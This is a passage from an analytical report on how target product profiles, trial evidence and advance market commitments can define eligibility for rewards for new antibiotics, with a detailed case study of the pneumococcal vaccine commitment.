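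The new profiles cover the mechanism of action, route, quality, safety, efficacy, how the body absorbs and clears the drug, access and affordability, according to CIDRAP's *WHO releases guidance for urgently needed new antibiotics*. CARB-X's lung table has no row for the mechanism, so a close relative of an existing antibiotic could meet it. WHO had already addressed this in its 2020 cystitis profile, which calls for drugs without cross-resistance, meaning that bacteria resistant to existing classes should not also resist the new drug. Laboratories can test that on current strains. The profile also specifies that the new drug should not encourage resistance to existing classes, which is much harder to establish before doctors have used the drug widely.

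Children also receive more attention, with specific guidance in the Gram-positive and meningitis profiles. In the AMR.Solutions newsletter *WHO new TPPs for antibacterial agents* (2026), John Rex, a physician who works in antibiotic development, says he expects WHO to extend the newborn sepsis profile to older children. He calls the profiles "entirely aspirational", but thinks they help to steer research and support the scoring systems that funders are developing for pull incentives.

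Some funders appear to follow profiles. Lammie and Dagne report that donors have invested in diagnostic tests for neglected tropical diseases because profiles were available. Terry and colleagues describe how the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, adopted WHO's profiles for epidemic diseases as its research priorities and then provided $350 million. CARB-X's urinary table shares some of its safety wording with WHO's cystitis profile. The CARB-X table requires the three-year shelf life that WHO only prefers, but omits the temperature and humidity that made WHO's criterion testable. None of this shows that the profiles led to better products, since donors may have wanted to fund the same diseases anyway.

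### What reviews of profiles found

Many profiles omit information a buyer would want. Terry and colleagues found that 58 (45%) of the 129 drug and vaccine profiles in WHO's directory in 2019 did not mention safety, although the standard form had a field for it. Their figures come from the directory's summaries, so some of the full documents may mention it. The profiles also covered diseases unevenly. Tuberculosis, malaria, HIV and Chagas disease (a parasitic infection) accounted for 40% of all 215 profiles, while many neglected tropical diseases had only one or two.

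It is often unclear how a profile's requirements were chosen. Cocco and colleagues reviewed 44 profiles for infectious disease tests. Sixteen did not explain how decisions were made, 11 did not give the sources behind the requirements, and 20 did not list which groups had taken part. Only one drew on pooled data from a systematic review. The thresholds may still be right, but a developer who cannot see why a test must be 95% accurate, for example, cannot judge whether 94% would be nearly as good or useless.

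Cocco and colleagues also found that every profile included technical performance, such as how reliably a test detects a substance, but few covered whether using the test would improve patients' health. None included cost-effectiveness. A test can detect an infection perfectly and still be a poor purchase if doctors would give the same treatment without it. Drug profiles that require a trial in patients have less of this problem, but a trial showing that a new drug works as well as existing ones doesn't show how much benefit it adds.

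A more recent scoping review, *Target product profiles*, covered 120 profiles for several types of health technology. It found limitations in how the profiles are designed and used, in the studies behind them and in the available evidence. It recommends further research after publication, studies of whether the product would work in practice, and regular updates. Updates keep guidance useful but expose developers to the same risk as a revised priority list.

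### Making affordability a requirement

Price is one of the vaguest parts of most profiles. Terry and colleagues found that few gave a specific figure, although the directory is for products intended for low- and middle-income countries. This may be partly because the directory's standard form had no field for price. Ten of WHO's profiles for diagnostic tests did include target prices, from $1 to $5 per test.

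The Meningitis Vaccine Project set a clear requirement for its African vaccine, a maximum price of $0.50 a dose. Officials in Africa had told the organisers during planning in 2002 that they could not afford more. The limit guided the research and development of the vaccine, MenAfriVac, and Terry and colleagues cite this early target as a major reason for the project's success. One successful project cannot show how often such targets work, and the same limit might have stopped a vaccine that was harder to manufacture.

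For an antibiotic, a funder could replace "affordable" with a maximum price per course in named countries, for a stated quantity and number of years. The developer could then estimate its income, and an auditor could check whether it had met these terms. Terry and colleagues accept that no single price suits every country. A price is also difficult to set before anyone knows what the drug will cost to make. A formula that allows a fixed margin above manufacturing cost would reduce that problem, but the funder would need access to the developer's accounts, and the developer would have less reason to cut its costs.

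### How much to demand

Each additional requirement makes a successful product more useful but reduces the chance of developing one. If a profile has ten minimum requirements and a candidate has an independent 90% chance of meeting each, it has only a 35% chance of meeting all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With an 80% chance on each, that drops to 11%. In real drugs the requirements are linked, since a chemical change that makes a molecule easier to swallow and absorb may also make it less safe. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower, but a long list of requirements can be very hard to meet even when each one is modest.

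An eleventh requirement with the same 90% chance would cut the overall probability by a tenth. To be worth adding, it would have to make a qualifying drug at least 11% more valuable on average (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11), and more than that if the longer list deterred some developers from trying. A requirement that the drug work in children might easily add that much value, but a third year of shelf life might not if hospitals would use the drug within two.

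A loose profile, by contrast, might lead a funder to pay a large reward for a drug that gives doctors almost nothing new. An intravenous drug for adults could meet CARB-X's minimum if it matched standard care, cost about as much and lasted three months in a refrigerator. Its main advantage would be activity against multidrug-resistant *P. aeruginosa*. But existing drugs still work against some multidrug-resistant strains, and the profile doesn't require activity against the strains that doctors cannot treat.

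The two columns fit Kremer's idea of a base price with bonuses, since the funder could pay the base price for the minimum and a bonus for each preferred characteristic. The funder would then have to decide how much each characteristic is worth. Profiles rarely help, because they list requirements but usually don't show how much of one would make up for a shortfall in another. With only such a list, a judge has no way to compare an oral drug that needs refrigeration with an intravenous one that keeps for three years at room temperature.

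WHO's method for ranking bacteria could be adapted to measure how much each characteristic of a drug matters. Specialists could compare pairs of imaginary drugs, and their choices would give each characteristic a weight. Cocco and colleagues report that some teams writing profiles for medical tests have already surveyed experts and users about such trade-offs. A funder could publish the weights with the profile, so that a developer choosing between a tablet and a longer shelf life would know which would earn more. Safety and activity against the target bacteria would still need fixed minimums, because convenience can't make up for failing on either.

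## How anyone knows that a new antibiotic is good

A target product profile can require a drug to work as well as standard care, but someone still has to find out whether it does. Funders who promise rewards for antibiotics rarely test the drugs themselves. They rely on the existing system for licensing medicines, in which developers produce most of the evidence and a regulator judges it. AI safety research has no equivalent system.

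| Step | What it can show | Who usually pays | Who is independent of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | The drug stops bacteria from growing | Developer, often with grants | Outside laboratories that repeat the tests |
| Animal studies | The drug cures an infection at a dose people could take | Developer, often with grants | Often nobody until the regulator reviews the data |
| Clinical trials | The drug works in patients and is reasonably safe | Developer | Hospital doctors to some extent, though the developer usually designs the trial |
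| Approval | Benefits exceed risks for a stated use | Taxpayers, and companies through fees | The regulator |
| Surveillance and later trials | Rare harms, resistance and results in ordinary use | Developers, governments and charities | Public laboratories and university researchers |

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

CARB-X's profile did not set a limit on the concentration of a drug needed to stop bacteria from growing. For approved drugs, that limit is called a breakpoint, and a strain counts as treatable if the concentration needed to stop it is no higher. US law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep a web page of breakpoints. Sulbactam–durlobactam, a treatment for *Acinetobacter baumannii*, has a breakpoint of 4 mg of sulbactam per litre. According to *New Perspectives on Antimicrobial Agents*, stopping 90% of strains in the laboratory takes 64 mg per litre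 of sulbactam alone, but only 2 mg with durlobactam added. Of 5,032 samples from patients around the world, 98.3% needed no more than the breakpoint.

These concentrations matter only if the drug reaches them at the site of the infection. Developers therefore treat infected animals to learn how much of the drug cures them and how long they need it. They then measure drug levels in people to choose a dose. FDA's *Antibacterial Therapies for Patients With an Unmet Medical Need* (2025) also recommends checking that the drug gets into the relevant tissue, such as the fluid that lines the lungs.

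Trials in people start with small groups, often healthy volunteers, and end with phase 3 trials, which usually compare the drug with an existing treatment. For patients with few other options, the FDA generally accepts safety data from about 300 people. That is enough to detect common side effects but not rare ones. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 will suffer that harm (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Doctors discovered that the antibiotic telithromycin could cause life-threatening liver damage only after regulators had approved it, as *Current economic and regulatory challenges in developing antibiotics for Gram-negative bacteria* recounts.

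To win approval, a developer must give FDA "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which the law defines as well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that it does. One trial can be enough if other evidence supports it. FDA's reviewers examine the developer's data but don't run their own trial. For a funder, FDA has an advantage over the adjudicators Kremer worried about, because it doesn't pay the reward and so saves no money by turning a drug down. But it decides only whether a drug's benefits exceed its risks for a stated use, not how much the drug adds to existing treatments. Some health agencies score that added benefit and use the score to set the payment.

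The evidence gets thinner after approval. Moja, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Reserve antibiotics*, reviewed the trials of seven last-resort antibiotics that regulators in Europe and the United States approved between 2010 and 2023. They found only five later studies that compared one of these drugs with another treatment, and those covered just two of the seven. None of the five assigned treatments at random, and such a study can make a good drug look bad if doctors give it mainly to their sickest patients.

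### How a non-inferiority trial works

In a non-inferiority trial, investigators randomly assign patients to the new drug or to an existing one, called the control. They compare an outcome such as deaths within 28 days. Chance affects the result, so they calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of differences reasonably compatible with the data. The new drug passes if even the worst end of that range is better than a margin fixed before the trial.

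FDA's *Hospital-Acquired Bacterial Pneumonia and Ventilator-Associated Bacterial Pneumonia* (2020) explains how the agency chose a margin of 10 percentage points for deaths from these infections. No trials have compared the control with a placebo in hospital pneumonia, so FDA used older studies. About 62% of patients died after inadequate or delayed treatment in two of these studies, and about 20% died on effective drugs in five others. FDA took the cautious end of the range around each estimate, 52% and 23%, which implies that treatment prevents at least 29 deaths per 100 patients. It reduced this to 20 because the comparison was not randomised, then halved that to 10 so that a new drug would have to keep a meaningful part of the benefit.

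The margin largely determines the size of the trial. If the developer expects the same mortality, *p*, in both groups, the number of patients needed in each is approximately:

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 1.28)² / d²

Here *d* is the margin. The 1.96 limits to 2.5% the chance of passing a drug that is worse by exactly the margin, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of passing a drug that is just as good as the control. With 20% mortality and a 10-point margin:

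n = 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 10.5 / 0.01 ≈ 336

A 5-point margin would require four times as many patients, about 1,344 per group, because the formula divides by the square of the margin. With 15% mortality and a 10-point margin, the formula gives 268 per group, matching the FDA's example.

Suppose 67 of 336 patients die on the control and 79 of 336 on the new drug. Mortality is 3.6 points higher on the new drug, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points lower to 9.8 points higher. The drug passes as non-inferior even though more patients died on it. A drug that truly raised mortality from 20% to 25% would have about a one-in-three chance of passing a trial of this size. A funder who reads "non-inferior" as "just as good" could therefore pay for a somewhat worse drug.

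Mistakes that blur the difference between the groups can also help a drug pass a non-inferiority trial, whereas they make it harder to show that one drug is better than another. If most patients have already received another effective antibiotic, for example, both groups will recover at similar rates whatever the trial drug does. FDA therefore advises investigators to exclude most patients who have had more than 24 hours of effective treatment.

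A trial's result also depends on which drug is used as the control. Moja and colleagues describe a trial of ceftolozane–tazobactam in urinary infections in which 26.5% of patients had bacteria resistant to the control, levofloxacin, but only 2.7% had bacteria resistant to the new drug, so the new drug was almost certain to clear more infections. If each new drug becomes the control for the next, small losses in effectiveness can also add up over several trials. The FDA tries to prevent this by asking for a control that reflects the current standard of care.

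A strict margin also has a drawback, because it can block a drug's approval. Regulators rejected iclaprim, a drug for resistant Gram-positive infections, because of a narrow margin, according to *Current economic and regulatory challenges*. A funder who used approval as the eligibility rule would also exclude drugs rejected for this reason.

### Why so few of the patients have resistant infections

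Funders want new antibiotics mainly for infections that existing drugs can't cure, but most trials enrol patients whose infections are treatable. Of the 19 phase 3 trials that Moja and colleagues reviewed, 14 were non-inferiority trials, and only four required patients to have carbapenem-resistant infections. For example, the developer of meropenem–vaborbactam added vaborbactam to protect meropenem, a carbapenem, from enzymes that destroy it. Yet in a trial of 550 patients with urinary infections, only 0.5% (about three people) had carbapenem-resistant bacteria. The results of a second trial, which focused on resistant infections, favoured the new drug, but that trial had only 77 patients, a control group on a mixture of treatments and no planned statistical test.

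The main reason is ethical. Doctors cannot randomly assign a seriously ill patient to a control drug that they expect to fail, as *Designing development programs for non-traditional antibacterial agents* explains. If they choose patients whose bacteria the control can kill, the control will cure most of them, which leaves the new drug little room to do better. The FDA recommends excluding patients whose bacteria are resistant to the control from the main analysis. This makes the comparison fairer, because beating a drug that cannot work would prove little, but it also removes the patients a funder cares about most.

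Trials in patients with resistant infections also face practical obstacles. Laboratories often need more than 48 hours to identify resistance, and doctors must start treatment before then. Some patients are too ill to consent. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* reports that trials restricted to highly resistant infections have been slow, expensive and hard to complete, and notes that public health agencies want these infections to stay rare. If regulators waited for enough patients to run a large trial, the drug would arrive after resistance had become common.

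Regulators have to infer whether the drug will cure resistant infections. The trial shows that a dose cures patients with treatable infections, and laboratory and animal studies show that the drug also kills resistant strains at the concentrations this dose produces, so the same dose should cure resistant infections. This is reasonable, since an antibiotic acts on the bacteria, and a strain's resistance to other drugs may not affect how well the new one works. But patients with resistant infections are often sicker, and FDA notes that drug levels vary more in seriously ill people, so some may get too little of the drug.

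Critics think regulators rely too heavily on this inference. *Focusing on antimicrobial resistant infections* argues that most of these trials enrol patients who already have effective treatments, exclude those who need better ones, and offer participants no expected benefit. Policymakers interviewed for *National Facilitators and Barriers to the Implementation of Incentives for Antibiotic Access* complained that new antibiotics show no greater benefit than old ones, and said that incentives should go only to drugs that meet a public health need.

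Cefiderocol provides a rare test of the inference. WHO expects the drug to work against carbapenem-resistant *A. baumannii*, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and Enterobacterales. *Cefiderocol versus standard therapy* (Paterson, Sulaiman and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the treatment doctors would otherwise have chosen for patients with bloodstream infections. The university-led trial had funding from a charity, a Singaporean research council and the drug's manufacturer. Within 14 days, 8% of patients on cefiderocol and 7% of the others had died, so the drug was non-inferior. Among the 127 patients with carbapenem-resistant infections, nine of 64 died on cefiderocol and six of 63 on other treatment. The interval for that difference runs from 7 percentage points in favour of cefiderocol to 16 against it. The result does not support the idea that cefiderocol saves more lives than the alternatives,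 though it may still be valuable when nothing else works.

Settling the question would take a far larger trial. To show that a drug cuts mortality from 20% to 15%, with the same error rates as before, investigators would need about 1,200 patients with resistant infections in each group. According to Moja and colleagues, the cefiderocol team screened more than 9,000 people to find its small resistant group. At that rate, finding 2,400 patients would mean screening about 170,000 people. A funder who required a trial this large before paying would probably get no drugs.

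One intermediate design is the nested trial, in which investigators test for non-inferiority among patients with treatable infections and for superiority among those with resistant ones. AMR.Solutions' *updated fda qa on antibacterials for unmet medical need* (2025) reports that FDA deleted the section on these trials from its guidance because they are difficult to interpret, although a footnote in the final version still allows them. FDA also notes that investigators can now enrol patients whose bacteria resist older drugs but not the control, because doctors have several drugs for some resistant infections. This would provide direct evidence about resistant infections without giving anyone a treatment that doctors expect to fail.

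### WHO's four innovation criteria

WHO judges new antibiotics by a different standard. Its annual review of drugs in development assesses them against four criteria:

- no known cross-resistance with existing antibiotics
- a new chemical class
- a new target, the molecule in the bacterium to which the drug binds
- a new mode of action, the way the drug kills bacteria or stops their growth

Of the four criteria, the absence of cross-resistance matters most. WHO's *Analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2025) treats the other three as clues to it when laboratory data are scarce. It also says the real test of innovation is whether a drug gives patients a significant extra benefit, which nobody can assess until the trials are complete, so it calls drugs that meet the criteria only "potentially innovative".

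The 2025 review covers 90 products in clinical development, down from 97 in 2023. Fifty of the 90 are traditional antibiotics, and the rest are alternatives such as viruses that attack bacteria. WHO applied the criteria to 27 traditional drugs for priority pathogens other than the tuberculosis bacterium, and found that five (19%) had no known cross-resistance. Another ten showed some signs of novelty, but their developers had not published enough data to rule out cross-resistance. In the tuberculosis pipeline, six of 18 drugs had no known cross-resistance.

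Missing data can therefore change the count considerably. In its news release, WHO counted 15 innovative products, including the ten with insufficient data. A funder who counted those ten would recognise three times as many innovative drugs as one who demanded proof, and would give developers less reason to publish unfavourable results. An eligibility rule should require the developer to supply the missing tests, and it should specify who assesses them. Nine of the 21 experts on WHO's advisory group disclosed potentially significant conflicts of interest, and WHO kept eight of them out of discussions about the products concerned.

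Approved drugs do worse on the criteria. Regulators worldwide authorised 16 traditional antibiotics between July 2017 and February 2025. WHO did not find any of them free of cross-resistance, although the evidence on three was inconclusive. Two of them, lefamulin and meropenem–vaborbactam, belonged to new chemical classes, and none had a new target or mode of action. Gepotidacin, which FDA approved for bladder infections a month after the review's cut-off date, belongs to a new class and has a new mode of action.

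### A new class and an old one

Lefamulin belongs to the pleuromutilins, a class of antibiotics that vets had long used in animals but doctors had used only on the skin. It was the first that doctors could give by mouth or into a vein, so WHO counts it as new. It is active against MRSA and macrolide-resistant *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, but it is approved only for pneumonia caught outside hospital, which doctors can usually treat with other drugs. It does not treat the resistant Gram-negative hospital infections for which new antibiotics are needed most.

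Sulbactam–durlobactam meets none of the four criteria. Doctors have used sulbactam since 1986, according to *Pathogen-Targeted Clinical Development to Address Unmet Medical Need*, and durlobactam comes from a known family of drugs that block the enzymes bacteria use to destroy antibiotics. But the combination treats carbapenem-resistant *A. baumannii*, which is in WHO's critical tier, and its developers tested it in patients with that infection.

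In that trial, called ATTACK, 12 of 63 patients (19%) died within 28 days on the new combination, compared with 20 of 62 (32%) on colistin, an older drug that often damages the kidneys. *Turning the Tide Against Carbapenem-resistant Acinetobacter baumannii* gives the confidence interval for the difference as 30 points in favour of the new drug to 3.5 points against it. The trial was too small to prove that the combination saves lives, but it easily met its 20-point margin and would have met a 10-point one. The safety advantage was clearer. *Sulbactam–Durlobactam in the Treatment of Multidrug-Resistant Acinetobacter baumannii* reports kidney damage in 13% of patients on the combination and 38% on colistin.

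If a reward required a drug to meet at least one of WHO's criteria, lefamulin would qualify and sulbactam–durlobactam would not, even though sulbactam–durlobactam is probably more useful to patients today. WHO warns that a drug which fails the criteria may still be useful, for example because it is safer or more active against priority pathogens. The criteria are justified mostly by future benefits. Bacteria that have spent decades evolving defences against one class may have none against another, so a new class could remain useful for longer and give chemists a starting point for better drugs. A funder who wants both present and future benefits would do better to pay a bonus for novelty than to make it a condition of payment.

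### When resistance erodes the benefit

An antibiotic can pass every test and become less useful a few years later. *Critical analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical development*, by Theuretzbacher, Bush and colleagues, describes how this began to happen to ceftazidime–avibactam, which works against bacteria with an enzyme called KPC. Mutant forms of the enzyme break down ceftazidime more effectively, and strains carrying them have emerged in patients during treatment. Some *P. aeruginosa* strains that became resistant during treatment with ceftolozane–tazobactam also resist ceftazidime–avibactam.

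Keeping a drug in reserve slows this process but may not stop it. Bacteria often carry several resistance genes on the same piece of mobile DNA, so heavy use of an unrelated antibiotic can also spread resistance to the new one. The drug's benefit can also vary by country. *Resistance of Acinetobacter baumannii Complex Clinical Isolates to Sulbactam–Durlobactam*, a 2025 review, found that resistance to the combination was still low overall, except in strains that make an enzyme called NDM. The drug is much less useful than its trial results suggest in hospitals where those strains are common, and it would become less useful elsewhere if they spread.

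Suppose a funder pays a lump sum for a drug that it expects to save 1,000 lives a year for ten years. If resistance cuts the number saved by 10% each year, the drug will save about 6,500 lives instead of 10,000. The trial results would still be correct, but the funder would have paid for about 3,500 lives that the drug did not save.

To limit this loss, the funder could pay in annual instalments and reduce them if resistance among the target bacteria passed a stated level. Public laboratories would have to test samples from the countries the funder cares about, using the same breakpoint each year. Resistance depends largely on how hospitals and farms use antibiotics, which the developer cannot control, so it would ask for a higher price to bear that risk.

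## A profile written into a contract: the pneumococcal vaccine commitment

When donors promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, they made a target product profile the legal test for payment. A vaccine had to meet every minimum requirement to be eligible for a share of the money, unless an independent committee relaxed a requirement.

The pneumococcus, *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, causes pneumonia, meningitis and blood infections. In 2007, WHO estimated that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. A vaccine existed, but by early that year only 16 countries, almost all rich, gave it routinely to all children. The vaccine also did not cover two strains that are common in Africa and Asia.

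Italy promised $635 million, the United Kingdom $485 million, Canada $200 million and Russia $80 million. Norway and the Gates Foundation promised $50 million each. The donors announced the commitment in 2007 and signed the legal agreements in June 2009. Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, ran the scheme. The World Bank held the money, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, bought the doses. The commitment ended in 2020, although some supply contracts run until 2029.

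### What manufacturers were promised

To take part, a manufacturer had to commit for ten years to supply a share of the 200 million doses that poorer countries were expected to need each year. It could charge no more than $3.50 a dose, which Gavi and the recipient countries paid between them. In return, it received the same share of the $1.5 billion fund.

Gavi gives the example of a firm that offers 50 million doses a year. That is a quarter of the target, so the firm is entitled to a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. Over ten years it would sell 500 million doses and receive an extra $3.50 on about the first fifth of them. Spread over all the doses, the subsidy averages 75 cents and brings the firm's income to at most $4.25 a dose.

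The contract therefore set the price and quantity, and the profile covered only the vaccine itself. This avoided the vague entries on affordability that weaken many other profiles.

### The hold-up problem

If donors had waited for the vaccines before negotiating a price, firms would have faced the hold-up problem. Once a firm has built a factory, it would rather accept a price that barely covers production than leave the factory idle, so a firm that expects to bargain later builds too little capacity.

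Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, set out the problem mathematically. All three had served in the group of economists that advised on the commitment's design. In their model, making a dose costs *c*, and the factory capacity for it costs *κ*. If the dose is worth *v* to the donor, it is worth supplying whenever *v* is at least *c* + *κ*. But when bargaining starts, the firm has already spent *κ*, so the two sides divide only the remaining gain, *v* − *c*. If the firm's share of that gain is *β*, it will build the capacity only when:

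β(v − c) ≥ κ, or v ≥ c + κ/β

If *c* and *κ* are $1 each and the firm expects to get half the gain, it will build capacity only for doses worth at least $3 to the donor, even though every dose worth more than $2 should be made. Children who would have received the doses worth between $2 and $3 go unvaccinated.

A subsidy doesn't necessarily solve this. The commitment's first design offered a fixed amount per dose until the fund ran out. If there is only one supplier, doubling the size of its factory empties the fund in half the time but doesn't change the total it collects. As long as the unspent money earns interest, the firm loses nothing by supplying doses slowly. In the model, such a fund adds no capacity, however large it is. The economists therefore recommended making each firm's share of the fund proportional to the supply it promised, and the donors adopted this.

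### What the profile required

WHO's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2007) set the minimum standard. Pneumococci come in about 90 varieties, called serotypes, which differ in their sugar coating, and each vaccine protects mainly against the serotypes it contains. An isolate is a sample of bacteria from a patient. The main terms were:

| Requirement | Minimum | Who judged it |
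|---|---|---|
| Serotypes | Cover at least 60% of isolates from invasive disease in the target region, and include serotypes 1, 5 and 14 | Committee |
| Children | Designed for children under five, and effective in those under two | Committee |
| Schedule | No more than three doses in the first year of life, with the first possible by six weeks | Committee |
| Route and form | Liquid, 0.5 ml a dose, injected into muscle or under the skin | Committee |
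| Immune response | Not inferior to a licensed pneumococcal vaccine, by WHO's criteria | WHO |
| Safety | Comparable to the licensed vaccine or better | WHO |
| Use with other vaccines | No clinically significant interference | WHO |
| Container | Single doses, or vials holding a few doses | WHO |
| Storage | At least 24 months at 2–8 °C, with a heat monitor on the vial | WHO |

Gavi's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)*, a companion document from December 2008, explains the choices. Every attribute had to be "unequivocal and measurable by vaccine developers", so a company could check its own candidate before spending money on a factory.

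The serotype row requires a vaccine to cover 60% of isolates, so the drafters had to specify which isolates. They used a 2008 analysis of 169 studies from 70 countries, with more than 60,000 isolates, and fixed it as the only basis for eligibility. Countries could use later updates to help choose a vaccine, but the updates could not make a vaccine ineligible. Even reliable national data showing lower coverage would not affect eligibility. This spared developers the uncertainty that a revised WHO priority list creates, but a country might be offered a vaccine that matched the serotypes in its region better than those infecting its own children.

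The 60% figure also has a clear origin, which is unusual for a profile. In a trial in The Gambia, a nine-serotype vaccine halved invasive pneumococcal disease and cut child deaths from all causes by 16%. A study based on that trial had found vaccination cost-effective in most of the countries Gavi supported. Pooled trials suggested that such vaccines prevent 88% of invasive disease from the serotypes they contain. To halve all invasive disease, a vaccine would therefore need to contain serotypes that cause about 57% of it (0.50 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.57). A 60% minimum would secure at least the benefit the study had assumed.

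A higher minimum would have made the vaccine much harder to manufacture. Six or seven well-chosen serotypes could reach 60% coverage in every region. Reaching 80% would have taken two to eight more in most regions and 14 more in Asia. The drafters worried that a higher minimum would leave fewer companies able to compete.

The profile required serotype 14 because it was the most common cause of disease in children everywhere. It also required serotypes 1 and 5, which were among the top three causes in the countries Gavi supported. Serotype 1 had also caused large meningitis outbreaks in Africa. The existing seven-serotype vaccine could not qualify because it contained neither serotype 1 nor serotype 5.

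WHO accepted immune response as a substitute for proof that a vaccine prevented deaths. A developer only had to show that its vaccine produced a response no worse than a licensed vaccine's. There was good evidence for this substitute, because researchers had combined several trials and found that an antibody level of at least 0.35 micrograms per millilitre, a month after the third dose, predicted protection against invasive disease. The link was much less consistent for ear infections, so the same measure would have been a poor basis for paying for protection against them.

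Some rows did not meet the drafting rule, because "comparable" safety and "clinically significant" interference both need judgement. The contract left these rows to WHO's prequalification process, in which specialists review vaccines that United Nations agencies might buy.

The companion document also described characteristics that were desirable but not essential, such as protection against drug-resistant strains. Vaccines earned no bonus for having them, but a better vaccine could still earn more because countries chose which eligible vaccine to order, and the subsidy depended on their orders.

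### Terms that could only become easier

Once the donors had set the profile, the independent committee could only loosen it. This protected investors from a form of hold-up that a fixed price cannot prevent. If a firm built a factory for a vaccine that covers 65% of isolates and the committee then raised the minimum to 70%, adding a serotype would mean new trials and perhaps years of delay. A buyer who could raise the standard could also threaten to do so unless the firm lowered its price.

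The donors accepted a risk in exchange, because vaccination can change which serotypes cause disease. After the United States introduced the seven-serotype vaccine, invasive disease from serotype 19A rose, and in Utah disease from serotypes outside the vaccine increased enough to offset much of the benefit. If 19A had become a leading cause of death in Africa, the committee could not have required vaccines to include it. But countries could have ordered a vaccine that contained it, which is one reason for letting them choose.

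The rule did not protect everyone equally. If the committee had lowered the minimum to 50%, a company that had already spent more to reach 60% would have faced cheaper rivals for the unallocated part of the fund. The profile also applied future WHO guidelines to some attributes, including the immune response, so WHO could have tightened part of the standard without the committee changing the profile. The contract could have prevented this by naming the edition of each guideline, as it did for the serotype data.

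### The committee and its decisions

The Independent Assessment Committee had nine members in 2016, with expertise in public health, economics, the vaccine industry, contract law and vaccine delivery. A separate panel of international experts appointed them and reviewed possible conflicts of interest. The committee also settled disputes and decided whether the long-term price cap needed adjusting.

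A firm applied for eligibility while WHO was reviewing its vaccine, and the committee had to meet within 30 business days of WHO's approval. Gavi records four such meetings between 2010 and 2017. At the first two, the committee approved GlaxoSmithKline's Synflorix, which covers ten serotypes, and Pfizer's Prevenar 13, which covers thirteen. At the others, it approved new four-dose vials of the same vaccines. Every decision was unanimous, and in 2017 the committee met the day after WHO's approval.

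Gavi's *Advance Market Committee (AMC) Independent Assessment Committee (IAC) Eligibility Determination Meeting* (2016), the public summary of one meeting, shows that little was left to argue about. Eight members joined a conference call that lasted 43 minutes, including an update on the whole programme. A WHO scientist went through the rows that WHO had judged, one of which cited a guideline that was obsolete by then. After an earlier meeting, the committee had asked for more data on the immune response, and the data showed that the four-dose vial performed about as well as the single-dose one. Prevenar 13 covered 70–85% of invasive isolates, depending on the region, which was well above the minimum.

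Some members worried that clinics would waste doses from opened vials, and that the new vial was hardly cheaper per dose, although it presumably saved the manufacturer money. The profile had no row for either concern. The committee approved the vial and recommended that Gavi monitor the waste. A committee with wider powers might have demanded a lower price, which a manufacturer would have feared when it decided to develop the vial.

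These meetings are good evidence that a clear profile can make decisions quick and predictable. They show less about whether the committee could have handled a hard case, because no candidate came close to failing.

### What the commitment delivered

Three vaccines qualified. The third, from the Serum Institute of India, did so in 2019 and reached the market in 2020, five years later than planners had expected. The consultancy Dalberg carried out the final evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), which found that supply to the 73 eligible countries had grown from 3 million doses in 2010 to about 150 million a year from 2016. By the end of 2020, UNICEF had bought 1.16 billion doses. Pfizer had received $698 million of the subsidy, GlaxoSmithKline $540 million and the Serum Institute $75 million.

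Boston Consulting Group's 2015 evaluation, *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines*, counted 49 million fully vaccinated children by the end of 2014 and estimated that vaccinating them had prevented 230,000 to 290,000 deaths by 2015. Kremer and colleagues later put the totals at more than 150 million children vaccinated and 700,000 lives saved. These figures include whatever the vaccines would have achieved without the commitment.

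The price to Gavi fell from $3.50 a dose to $2.90 for the first two manufacturers, and the Serum Institute offered its vaccine at $2. Lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more, and the US government $137. Even so, the final evaluation found the scheme fairly ineffective at making firms compete on price. The Serum Institute joined late, and the size of each firm's subsidy depended on how much it supplied. A firm that cut its price got its subsidy sooner but didn't get a larger one.

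Some campaigners argued that $3.50 was well above the cost of manufacture. Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant comparison is with the lowest price a firm would accept, which donors did not know, and that losing a supplier would do far more harm, through lives lost, than paying too high a price. They calculate that offering $2 would have been a mistake if it created even a 4% risk that the firms would refuse, though that threshold depends on what else the savings could have bought. They concede that at least one firm would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

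### How much the commitment caused

Both evaluations concluded that the commitment made little or no difference to how fast new vaccines arrived. When the donors chose pneumococcal disease in 2006, two candidates that fitted the later profile were already in advanced development, and both reached the market when their makers had expected. None of the five manufacturers that Dalberg interviewed said that the commitment had significantly accelerated its research on new vaccines. The Serum Institute had also received a grant from the Gates Foundation, so its vaccine cannot be credited to payment on delivery alone. Another candidate failed because its maker, SK Chemicals, lost a patent case against Pfizer, a problem that no subsidy addressed.

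The profile may have had more influence on later entrants. It came too late to shape the first two vaccines, but Dalberg credits it with showing other companies which serotypes and containers poorer countries needed. The commitment also encouraged firms to develop multi-dose vials, which take up less refrigerated space. One multinational said it would probably not have invested in its vial without the commitment.

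The commitment's effect on manufacturing capacity is harder to separate from the firms' earlier plans. GlaxoSmithKline reported investing $400 million in capacity, and Pfizer more than $100 million. GlaxoSmithKline said the commitment had given it the confidence to invest. But both firms had planned some expansion before the contracts existed, and the new capacity also served other markets.

Kremer and colleagues estimated the commitment's effect on vaccination by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with the one against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. Gavi supported both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an advance commitment. Its coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine, and more than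 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

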